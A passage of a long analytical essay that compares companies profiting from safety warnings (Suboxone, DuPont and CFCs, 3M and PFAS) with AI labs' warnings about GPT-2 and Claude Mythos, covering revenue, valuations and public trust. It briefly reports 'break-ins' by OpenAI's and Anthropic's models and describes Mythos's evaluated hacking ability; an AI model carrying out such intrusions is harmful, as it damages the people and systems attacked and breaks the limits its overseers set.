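| Thalidomide and lenalidomide | Severe birth defects | Strict control over which patients received it | Good |
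| Thalidomide and lenalidomide | Severe birth defects | No samples for generic makers | Poor, because rivals could run their tests under similar precautions |

One sign of a poor fit is that the company does not follow its own advice. Purdue stopped shipping crushable tablets about two years and seven months before it asked the FDA to withdraw their approval, but Reckitt was still selling bottled tablets while its petition was pending. The sign is not conclusive, because a company that wants to move patients to a new product before a patent expires also has a reason to withdraw the old one early.

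Another sign that a company is using safety to keep out rivals is that it rejects a narrower remedy that would protect people equally well. Celgene could have supplied samples to generic makers under conditions approved by the FDA. Similarly, an AI lab that cites danger to restrict access to a model might be able to admit outside testers under supervision.

Regulators can also judge whether a proposal fits the evidence much faster than they can establish a company's motive. The FDA took five months to compare Reckitt's proposal with the case reports and reject it. The FTC spent years looking for evidence of what the company had intended. Reckitt at first withheld about 37,000 documents as confidential legal communications, and handed over about 13,000 of them only after the agency objected. If the FDA had waited for proof of bad faith, it would have kept generic Suboxone off the market for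 most of the decade.

The test cannot predict how people will respond to a remedy. Crush-resistant tablets were a sensible way to stop people from crushing them, but many users switched to heroin. A company whose proposal fits the danger badly may also still be right about the danger. The FDA rejected Reckitt's demands about packaging but kept the warnings about children and required generic Suboxone makers to give patients the same warnings.

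## Chemicals: warnings from firms that owned the substitute

While a drug company can criticise its old medicine once most patients have moved to the new one, chemical makers have sometimes turned against a whole family of their own chemicals. The best-known example is DuPont, which opposed limits on ozone-destroying gases for more than a decade and then helped governments to ban them. DuPont's history only partly supports the conclusion, often drawn by critics, that companies admit a danger once they can sell the replacement. It had identified possible replacements by the late 1970s, but it did not support international limits until 1986, when it expected governments to restrict the old gases anyway.

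### DuPont's promise of the 1970s

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. They were cheap, non-toxic and hard to burn. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, suggested that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine would turn ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation, into ordinary oxygen. Each chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it could destroy many ozone molecules.

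DuPont then had more than half of US capacity for making CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). It promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile, it asked politicians to wait two or three years for more research and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

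In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other consumer goods companies followed. This put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The US government then banned most uses of CFCs in aerosols. American producers now had too many factories, and CFC prices barely kept up with inflation for more than a decade. European producers kept selling CFCs for spray cans.

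*The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) reports that DuPont spent about $70 million on research into substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s. Its scientists found several, but each was too toxic or too expensive. In the early 1980s the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped paying for the research. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that the substitutes “could never hope to compete because they were more expensive”.

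DuPont needed a law before it could sell its CFC substitutes widely, because a warning to customers would not have been enough. The filter in Kent cigarettes was supposed to protect the smoker who bought them, but a refrigerator maker that paid more for a safer gas would protect the ozone layer for everyone, including competitors that kept buying the cheaper gas.

### Why DuPont came to support limits

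In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica disappeared each spring. Nobody had predicted such a fast or large loss, and researchers still disagreed about whether CFCs were the cause. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tried. Senior managers accepted their advice that the world should hold production at its existing level, and in September DuPont announced its support for international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve production by 2000.

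Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont changed its position largely because it expected to profit. It was earning little from ordinary CFCs, and it expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price, so selling a fifth as much would bring in at least the same revenue. DuPont would also face fewer competitors, because making the substitutes required difficult engineering and factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

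Customers could afford the increase. Suppose a $600 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs. A replacement costing ten times as much would add $18, or 3%, to the refrigerator's cost. But the maker will not volunteer to pay this while a competitor can still use the $2 gas.

DuPont also had good reason to prefer an international rule to a national one. US manufacturers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of American restrictions on aerosols, and DuPont would not support the Protocol until US officials could assure it that European producers would gain no advantage. By 1986 it thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. A global limit with a slow timetable was better for DuPont than a fast national ban, even if the company made no money from the substitutes.

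### Separating profit from science

DuPont's managers gave a simpler explanation: they had followed the science. The strongest evidence for this comes from March 1988. On 4 March Heckert wrote in a letter that the science did not require dramatic cuts, according to *Du Pont*, a paper by campaigners critical of the company. On 15 March an expert group, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The scientific evidence had changed in those 20 days, while the commercial prospects of the substitutes can hardly have changed much.

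One DuPont manager told Congress that nobody had discussed the decision's financial effect that week. That may be true, but the managers had been preparing for substitutes since 1986 and would not have needed to discuss it. They also knew that the panel's findings would make governments act sooner. The new science may therefore have triggered the announcement partly by changing what DuPont expected the law to require.

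The promised phase-out was also less abrupt than it sounded. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas, a DuPont manager, described an orderly phase-out by the turn of the century, which gave the company about twelve years. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that substitutes for key uses such as refrigeration were at least five years away, and put the whole CFC market at $2.7 billion a year.

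Comparing DuPont with its European competitors is more informative than the dates. In 1986, ICI in Britain and Atochem in France had access to much the same published science as DuPont, but European producers accepted only limits loose enough to let output keep growing. They still had their aerosol customers, so they had more to lose, and they suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes. Each side supported the policy that suited its business, so profit probably explains much of the difference. DuPont may also have understood the science better, since McFarland was the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel.

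DuPont changed its advice about timing again between 1990 and 1991. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause “severe economic and social disruption”, according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign website that collects industry predictions. In 1991 its executives encouraged the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to speed up the timetable. By then, new measurements over the Arctic had strengthened the case for acting quickly. But DuPont had also planned to start commercial production of a leading substitute, HFC-134a, by the end of 1990, so either the scientific evidence or its commercial interest could explain the change.

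The two explanations are easier to tell apart in the case of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which DuPont wanted to sell as temporary replacements for CFCs. HCFCs also damage ozone, though much less than CFCs. DuPont hoped they would meet up to 40% of future demand for CFCs. When environmental groups asked for limits on HCFCs, DuPont told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could soon replace CFCs. It reasonably argued that without HCFCs, customers would keep using CFCs for longer. But a company guided only by ozone science would have had less reason to defend HCFCs so hard.

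DuPont seems to have stopped resisting when the scientific evidence became too strong, and the prospect of selling substitutes helps to explain why it led the industry instead of waiting for governments to force it to act.

### How much DuPont gained

DuPont supported its new position by spending more than $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, which Falkner describes as the largest research effort of its kind. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the big producers benefited substantially, while small producers, especially in developing countries, lost because they could not make the new chemicals. They call such an alliance between environmentalists and business one of “the green and the greedy”, which is similar to Yandle's idea of Baptists and bootleggers. But they do not give DuPont's profits from the substitutes, so the size of its gain is uncertain.

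DuPont gained less than it had planned, because helping to ban CFCs did not ensure that customers would buy its substitute. The most profitable part of its remaining CFC business was selling to electronics companies, which used CFCs to clean circuit boards. Many of these companies switched to water-based cleaning, or found ways to make boards that needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont's substitute.

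Congress also introduced a windfall tax on CFCs, which took some of the extra money producers could earn as the gases became scarce, and decided to phase out HCFCs eventually. These measures show that a government can act on a company's warning without letting it keep all the profit or choose the remedy.

### HFCs and the next substitute

The longer-term replacements for CFCs were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. DuPont and its competitors were racing to sell them in the late 1980s despite concern about their effect on the climate. By 2016 the world's use of HFCs was growing by 10% to 15% a year, mainly because the Montreal Protocol was phasing out the older chemicals, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

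That October, governments meeting in Rwanda agreed to add HFCs to the Protocol. Under this agreement, the Kigali Amendment, richer countries will cut production and use by 85% by 2036, and developing countries will cut theirs by 80% or 85% by the mid-2040s. The Secretariat expects this to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World HFC production peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

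Companies had newer refrigerants to sell by the time Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020, which requires the United States to cut HFCs by 85% by 2036. American manufacturers supported the act and the detailed rules that the Biden administration added in 2023, according to *California sues EPA over delayed climate-friendly coolant rule* (Chemnick, 2026). One supporter was the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, which DuPont had helped to found in 1980 as the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist CFC regulation.

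In May 2026 the Trump administration gave supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses five or six more years to stop buying new equipment that uses HFCs. The EPA called the old deadlines "burdensome and unrealistic" in a fact sheet on the *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026), and estimated that the change would save $976 million by 2050. The estimate did not include the losses of manufacturers that had prepared for the earlier deadlines.

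Those manufacturers objected strongly. Hillphoenix, which makes grocery refrigerators that use carbon dioxide instead of HFCs, had tripled the workforce at a Georgia factory. John Hurst, the Alliance's executive director, complained that the EPA was “rewarding the companies that did not invest”, including foreign ones that could keep selling old equipment in the United States (Chemnick (2026), in *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda*). By late July 2026, several manufacturers' groups, an environmental organisation and 18 states had sued the agency.

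Some companies went to court when the government relaxed the restriction, which is unusually clear evidence that they expected to profit from it. But other industry groups had asked for the relaxation and challenged the original rule in court, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026). The manufacturers talked to the EPA largely about orders, jobs and stranded investment. They had little need to warn anyone about HFCs, since scientists had already done so and Congress had passed the law.

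### 3M stops and DuPont starts

Chemical makers do not always profit when they give up a harmful product. On 16 May 2000 the American manufacturer 3M announced that it would stop making a group of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals. It had used one of them, PFOS, in Scotchgard fabric protector, food packaging and firefighting foam. It also made a related chemical, PFOA, and sold it to DuPont, which needed it to make Teflon.

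The affected products brought in about 2% of 3M's sales of nearly $16 billion, or about $320 million a year, and about 1,500 employees had jobs connected with them. 3M (2000) expected a one-time charge of around $200 million. Its announcement was hardly a warning, because 3M described the products as safe and said that the small amounts in people's bodies posed no health risk. On the same day, the EPA (2000) said that, according to 3M's own data, PFOS accumulates in human and animal tissue and could pose a long-term risk. The EPA also said that it had negotiated with 3M beforehand, so the decision was less spontaneous than 3M had suggested.

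3M's shares rose by $4.125 that day to $90.06, a gain of about 4.8%, according to edie's *Phase-out of POP-like chemical turns spotlight on fluorocarbons*. Investors may have approved of the decision, but the rise could also be due to 3M's forecast, in the same announcement, that its 2001 earnings would be somewhat higher than analysts expected.

Both companies had known about possible dangers for much longer than the public. In 1975 two university researchers told 3M that they had found a fluorine compound in samples from blood banks, and suggested it might come from products such as Scotchgard. In its later account, 3M emphasises that it lacked the tools to measure these chemicals directly in the 1970s and found them throughout the US population in the late 1990s. The lack of a precise test explains some of the delay, but 3M could have told the public about the earlier finding.

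DuPont learned from 3M in 1981 that PFOA might cause birth defects in rats. It tested the blood of pregnant employees and found that the chemical had passed from a mother to her unborn child. In 1984 it found PFOA in tap water near its factory in West Virginia. DuPont did not give the EPA these results at the time. In 2005 it agreed to pay $16.5 million over its failure to report what it knew, without admitting liability. 3M paid about $1.5 million in 2006 over its own reporting violations.

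After 3M stopped selling PFOA, DuPont opened its own plant in North Carolina in 2002 to make it. Other companies, especially in China, began producing more PFOS. 3M gave up sales and spent money to leave the market. Its decision reduced pollution from its own factories, but it could not end production elsewhere as an international ban could have.

DuPont's choice on PFOA contrasts with its 1988 promise to stop making CFCs. *DuPont and the Limits of Corporate Environmentalism* (Rome, 2019) reports that the company's new chief executive, Edgar Woolard, called for "corporate environmentalism" in 1989. But DuPont had no replacement for PFOA ready in 2002, and Teflon was very valuable. Anyone with the right instruments could study the ozone layer, whereas much of the evidence about PFOA was in company files.

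Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales examined those files in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2017) and concluded that DuPont's pollution had been a rational business decision, given reasonable assumptions about its chances of getting caught. The company profited for decades before it had to pay most of the damages. If Shapira and Zingales are right, managers could reasonably have expected silence to be more profitable than a warning when they made the decision.

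| Company and chemical | Replacement | Outlook for regulation | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, CFCs, early 1980s | Identified but expensive | Less likely than before | Stopped funding research on substitutes |
| DuPont, CFCs, 1986 | Identified but expensive | Likely | Supported international limits |
| 3M, PFOS, 2000 | Incomplete | Under discussion with the EPA | Stopped production |
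| DuPont, PFOA, 2002 | None ready | Uncertain | Began production |

In these four decisions, the outlook for regulation predicts a company's choice better than whether it owned a substitute. Four decisions are too few to prove a rule, and 3M also found it easier to stop making the chemicals because they were a small part of its business. But a substitute seems to be worth most when a company expects the law to remove the cheaper original.

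3M eventually had a substitute to advertise. In 2006 the EPA asked eight companies to work toward eliminating PFOA by 2015. Dyneon, a 3M subsidiary, developed the substitute and announced that it expected to meet the goal seven years early.

The settlements were far larger than any such benefit. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's Teflon business, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 personal injury claims. In 2023 Chemours, DuPont and a related company agreed to pay water suppliers $1.185 billion over contamination with fluorinated chemicals. 3M agreed to pay at least $10.3 billion, about 32 times the annual sales it gave up in 2000. In June 2026 the US government proposed a further $450 million settlement with Chemours, according to ACHR News' *Chemours Agrees to $450 Million PFAS Pollution Settlement* (2026).

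3M had made these chemicals for decades and had sold firefighting foam that polluted many water supplies, so its much larger bill does not mean that courts punished it for speaking first. Stopping production may have saved 3M money, since the bill might well have been even larger if it had continued, but it still had to pay for what it had already sold.

### Responsible Care and the shared reputation

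Chemical companies also tried together to reassure the public. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the main US trade association created Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to adopt.

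In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members then reduced pollution faster than other chemical firms. They used the toxic-release reports that had hurt share prices when first published in 1989. Their data covered 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and type.

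Companies with dirtier factories were more likely to be members. In the main comparisons, members also improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis, which in effect compared companies before and after they joined or left, found no significant effect of membership. However, most companies did not change their membership during the period, so this analysis had little data to draw on. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up improvement than that it made members worse.

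Total emissions, weighted for toxicity, still fell by nearly half across the industry. A company could therefore truthfully advertise both its membership and its progress, even though the programme might have caused none of it. Members assessed themselves, the programme did not require outside checks, and the association had expelled no member for failing to follow the codes. King and Lenox suggest that such a programme can act as a smoke screen, because careless companies can make the same public commitments as careful ones.

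### Why a profitable warning can still be true

DuPont hoped to profit from restrictions on CFCs, and CFCs really were destroying the ozone layer. In the autumn of 1987, scientists using research aircraft found chlorine compounds in the Antarctic ozone hole, which tied the ozone loss to chlorine. Neither these scientists, nor the British team in Antarctica, nor Molina and Rowland had substitutes to sell. The ozone layer has since begun to heal, and INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026) says the company's decision contributed to the recovery.

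A profit motive makes a company's warning weaker evidence. If the company would have given the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning should neither raise nor lower our belief in the danger. The same reasoning applies to denials. DuPont had a financial reason to cast doubt on the ozone theory in the 1970s, so anyone who dismissed its support for limits in 1986 because of its motives should have dismissed its earlier doubts as well.

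As with the medicines, the company's warning was more reliable than its advice about what to use instead. Governments later had to restrict both substitutes that DuPont promoted, HCFCs and HFCs. A regulator can accept a company's warning and still ask independent experts whether the product the company wants to sell next is safe. Like PFOA, though, an unreleased AI model is hard for those experts to study without the company's help.

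## What AI firms gained and lost after their warnings

Outsiders can rarely test a lab's warning about an unreleased model when it is made, but they can judge it once other people have used the model. Enough time has passed to judge OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 and Anthropic's 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI received a promise of $1 billion within six months of its warning, and Anthropic raised $65 billion within two months of its own. In both cases, though, investors had better reasons to invest than the warning.

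### GPT-2 and Microsoft's billion

In February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest version of GPT-2 because it worried that people would use the full version to mass-produce misleading news, spam and impersonations. The smallest version had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI released larger versions in stages that year, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since admitted that the fears were misplaced.

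The delay at least gave researchers time to measure the danger. A Cornell team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, so the last release added little to what anyone could already download. People later produced spam and fake reviews in large quantities, but with better and cheaper successors to GPT-2.

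Withholding the model brought OpenAI much more press coverage than a language model usually received in 2019. Soon afterwards, in March, OpenAI changed from being purely a non-profit by creating a company that could pay investors a limited return. In July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in that company.

Microsoft had a strong motive of its own. That June, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he was very worried about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in machine learning. A court released the email, heavily redacted, in 2024. GPT-2 may well have helped persuade Microsoft that OpenAI could close the gap, but OpenAI published the model's test scores on the same day as the warning, and a company worried about Google would care mostly about the scores. OpenAI also had no language model on sale until 2020, so the warning could not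 have increased its sales before then.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale because it was so good at hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Mythos to find and repair flaws in important software. It named eleven launch partners, including Amazon's cloud business, the bank JPMorganChase, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

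The credits were less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue for that quarter. Withholding the model from everyone else probably cost more in lost sales, depending on whether Anthropic had enough computing power to offer it to the public. Later that year the company was so short of computing power that it spent $5 billion in one quarter on expensive short-term supply. A firm with such a shortage loses fewer sales by restricting a new model, because it might have struggled to serve all the customers anyway. The partners were also among the world's richest potential customers, so Glasswing also served as a very good product trial.

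A week later, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its own model with fewer restrictions on security work, to users who had proved their identity. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026) described it as an apparent answer to Mythos. But OpenAI had started the access programme in February, so it had not simply copied Anthropic.

By 22 May the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Even if the partners had spent all their credits, the total would be less than $10,000 per flaw. The company said software security now depended on how quickly people could check and fix the flaws. On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

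On 9 June, nine weeks after the warning, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was in the same class as Mythos, but it had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Supporters of the advertising view can point out that the company made a model famous by withholding it and then sold a closely related one. A company that needed two months to build safeguards would also have done this. Awkwardly for Anthropic, it had just described a long queue of flaws awaiting repair, many of which must still have been open when Fable 5 went on sale.

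### How accurate the Mythos warning was

The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence two days after the release of Fable 5. According to its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic had claimed a leap in two abilities that an attacker needs: finding flaws in software and exploiting flaws already found.

The evidence that Mythos is good at exploiting flaws is strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (margin of error three to thirteen months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general model released soon after Mythos, was about three months ahead (one to five months). These margins are wide, so the size of Mythos' lead is uncertain. Mythos also took over one simulated network in three of ten attempts, which no other tested model managed to do. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s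 cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also called the model a step up over its predecessors in a field where AI was already improving quickly.

Some sceptics argued that Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI traces part of this disagreement to an early version of Mythos, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Partners received a much stronger version in April.

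It is less clear that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, those organisations were spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched it with several other AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Elsewhere, partners praised Mythos for raising few false alarms, which saves people a lot of checking.

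The warning about Mythos was therefore much more accurate than the one about GPT-2, so if it also worked as advertising, it was mostly truthful. It was weakest where it implied a contrast with earlier models, which could already find many dangerous flaws.

### Revenue before and after the warnings

Anthropic's quarterly sales allow a comparison of growth before and after Mythos. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the prospectus's figures for the first halves of 2025 and 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the later quarters, from the amended filing. The figure for late 2025 is the year's total of $4.6 billion, reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026), minus the earlier quarters.

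| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Warnings during the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | About $2.1 billion | About 49% | No model withheld |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | About 130% | No model withheld |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | Mythos; *When AI builds itself* |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | Employees' letter; Amodei on a swarm of agents |

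The company's sales more than doubled in the quarter that ended a week before the Mythos announcement, and grew only slightly faster in the next quarter. If the warning had driven the company's growth, sales growth should have sped up more.

Monthly figures support the advertising view slightly more. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which is roughly what the company would earn in a year at the current pace of sales. This rose from $14 billion in February to $19 billion in March, $30 billion in April and more than $47 billion by late May. It grew 36% in the month before the warning and 58% in the next. But ordinary customers could not buy Mythos in either month, and the company was improving its other products throughout.

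Coding tools better explain much of the growth. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, launched in 2025 and reached annualized sales of $1 billion within six months. By February 2026 that figure had passed $2.5 billion, about 18% of the company's total. Programmers also use Claude through other companies' products, so coding's full share was larger.

The third quarter is harder to fit with the advertising view. It was the first full quarter in which the public could buy Fable 5, and the warnings were more frequent than ever, but revenue growth fell to 47%. The increase in dollars was also smaller than in the second quarter. Mowshowitz blames disappointing versions of Claude Opus, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and Anthropic's rules on retaining Fable customers' data. If Anthropic keeps that data to catch misuse, it lost some sales because it took the danger seriously.

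Price cuts explain a smaller part of the slowdown. They reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Without them, growth would have been about 52%. Very fast growth also becomes harder to sustain as a company gets bigger, so the slowdown does not prove that warnings put customers off.

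None of this rules out a slower effect from a reputation for safety. To test for one, researchers would need to ask buyers why they chose Claude, and preferably compare them with similar companies that chose a rival.

### What investors paid for

Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $965 billion in May, when it overtook OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Its initial public offering in November valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026)).

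Revenue grew faster than the company's valuation. The company was worth about 27 times its run-rate revenue in February, 21 times in May and 19 times in November, when the latest run-rate was $81 billion. Investors were paying less for each dollar of sales as the warnings grew louder. Valuations usually fall relative to sales as growth slows, and the warnings may have kept the ratio from falling further. But investors didn't have to find danger attractive to value the company at $1.5 trillion.

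Share prices from before the listing are only indirect evidence. Several cybersecurity companies' shares fell in late March 2026, after a leak revealed that Anthropic was testing Mythos. Investors apparently thought that a model good at hacking could also replace some security products, which supports the idea that the same ability can be both dangerous and useful. The fall does not show that the warning contributed to it, because a leak about an equally able model without any warning might have had the same effect. Looking only at price changes on 7 April would also miss much of the reaction, because investors had already known about the model for nearly two weeks.

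An apparently stronger example came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). They closed 15.86% higher, while the Nasdaq Composite, an index of shares on that exchange, rose 1.45% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026). Because the shares beat the index by more than 14 percentage points, it looks as if investors rewarded caution.

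At least two other pieces of news could explain the rise. *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes it mainly to rumours that the company was about to announce a breakthrough in encryption. There were also rumours of strong November sales, according to *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. The shares had already gained 10.98% in the previous session, before Amodei's announcement (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026). They had traded for only six days before the announcement, far too short a time to work out how they normally move with the market.

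In a proper event study, researchers would choose the warnings without looking at the share price, record the minute each became public, and exclude any that coincided with financial results, product launches or large rumours. They would then compare the rest with announcements of similar abilities that did not mention danger.

The study would also need many warnings. If Anthropic's daily share return typically differs from its expected return by 5 percentage points, researchers would need about 100 unrelated warnings to distinguish an average effect of one point from chance. They could instead study Amazon and Alphabet, which own parts of Anthropic and have long price histories. But if Anthropic made up 3% of an owner's value, a warning that raised Anthropic's value by 10% would raise the owner's share price by only 0.3%, which would be easy to miss.

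### Public distrust

Polls from 2026 show that the American public has little trust in AI. Gioino reports that nearly half of adults under 30 told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, a sharp increase from a year earlier. Trust in businesses' use of AI fell after rising for two years. Most Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too fast, and only a small minority expected its effect over the next two decades to be positive. Quinnipiac found similarly low trust.

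In August 2026, Amodei argued that talk of risk by him and other chief executives had not caused this distrust. He said the industry had not yet delivered enough of the benefits it had promised, such as cures for diseases. He also pointed out that he had written one major essay on the risks of AI and one on its benefits.

Amodei has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but earlier surveys give him some support. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. It then stayed close to 50% for the next two years, although Altman spent much of that time reassuring people. If executives' warnings controlled public opinion, one might expect concern to have fallen when they softened.

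The jump itself is weaker evidence for either side. Millions of people tried ChatGPT in the same months that the extinction statement appeared, so the surveys cannot separate the effects of the two. The warnings probably had some effect, because in the Zurich experiments headlines about extinction made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe.

Warnings about jobs, which Amodei has also given, may have done more damage. In tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about work or relationships worried people more than messages about extinction. Young adults also have the most to fear if AI takes over junior office jobs. But they can see the job market for themselves and would probably be worried even if no executive had mentioned it.

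The labs' conduct must have mattered too. A person who distrusts AI after the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is reacting to what the models did, though the companies' earlier warnings may have made it more frightening.

### Data centres and the Pentagon

Local opposition to data centres began before the most prominent warnings. Data Center Watch, which tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents mostly complained about electricity bills, water, noise and land use, which would be reasons to object even if AI were harmless. Fear of AI may have brought them more allies, but it is unlikely to have started most of these campaigns.

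Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because this could include mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Nolan reports that a district court found in August that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In September, a divided appeals court upheld the supply-chain label, and the company asked the full court to reconsider.

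The company's refusal was the main cause of this loss. If it had signed the contract, it might have avoided the dispute, however often it warned about autonomous weapons. But the district court found that the government had punished the company for its public statements. Sacks had also accused it of spreading fear months before, so some officials may already have wanted to punish it.

Anthropic's losses from the dispute are harder to estimate. The company told investors that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation and make customers delay purchases, however the lawsuits ended. But its revenue more than doubled in the quarter when the dispute began, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps, evidently helped by some customers who liked that the company had refused the Pentagon.

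### Investigations and disappointed allies

Regulators in the United States and Europe are also examining the labs. According to CBS News, the FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection inquiry. The agency reportedly wanted information about safety incidents and safeguards. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies.

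The break-ins are a much more direct cause of the investigations than general warnings about extinction, which regulators don't appear to be examining. But the companies had disclosed many of these incidents themselves, so a regulator that punishes them should take care not to discourage other labs from disclosing theirs. Claims of safety also carry a legal risk, because the FTC can act against businesses that deceive their customers. A lab that advertises its caution makes more promises that the agency can check against its conduct.

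Anthropic has also lost support among people who agree with it about the danger. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Jacob Coxon spoke to them. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months, and some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to the practice it warned about. Anthropic's warnings gave these critics more reason to accuse it of hypocrisy, but they objected to what it was building and would hardly have been satisfied if it had stopped warning people.

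### Who gains and who pays

Corporate buyers probably rewarded Anthropic for seeming careful, and Glasswing gave it close contact with some of the largest of them. Glasswing's partners gained early access to a powerful tool. Millions of people outside the project gained safer software, but programmers at other organisations had to check and fix thousands of reported flaws, and many people who maintain free software are volunteers.

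Public distrust also harms companies that gave no warnings. A town whose residents were frightened by one lab's chief executive can reject another company's data centre. Meta and Nvidia may lose customers or building permits because of warnings that their leaders never gave. The large cigarette companies were in a similar position in 1953, when they lost smokers as smaller rivals used fear in their advertising.

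Local opposition to data centres used to hurt mostly others, but it now threatens Anthropic's own plans, because the company has committed itself to about $895 billion of spending, nearly all on computing and infrastructure. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in value in May and then warned more often, although using fear as advertising should appeal less to a company as it grows.

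## What AI firms asked governments to do

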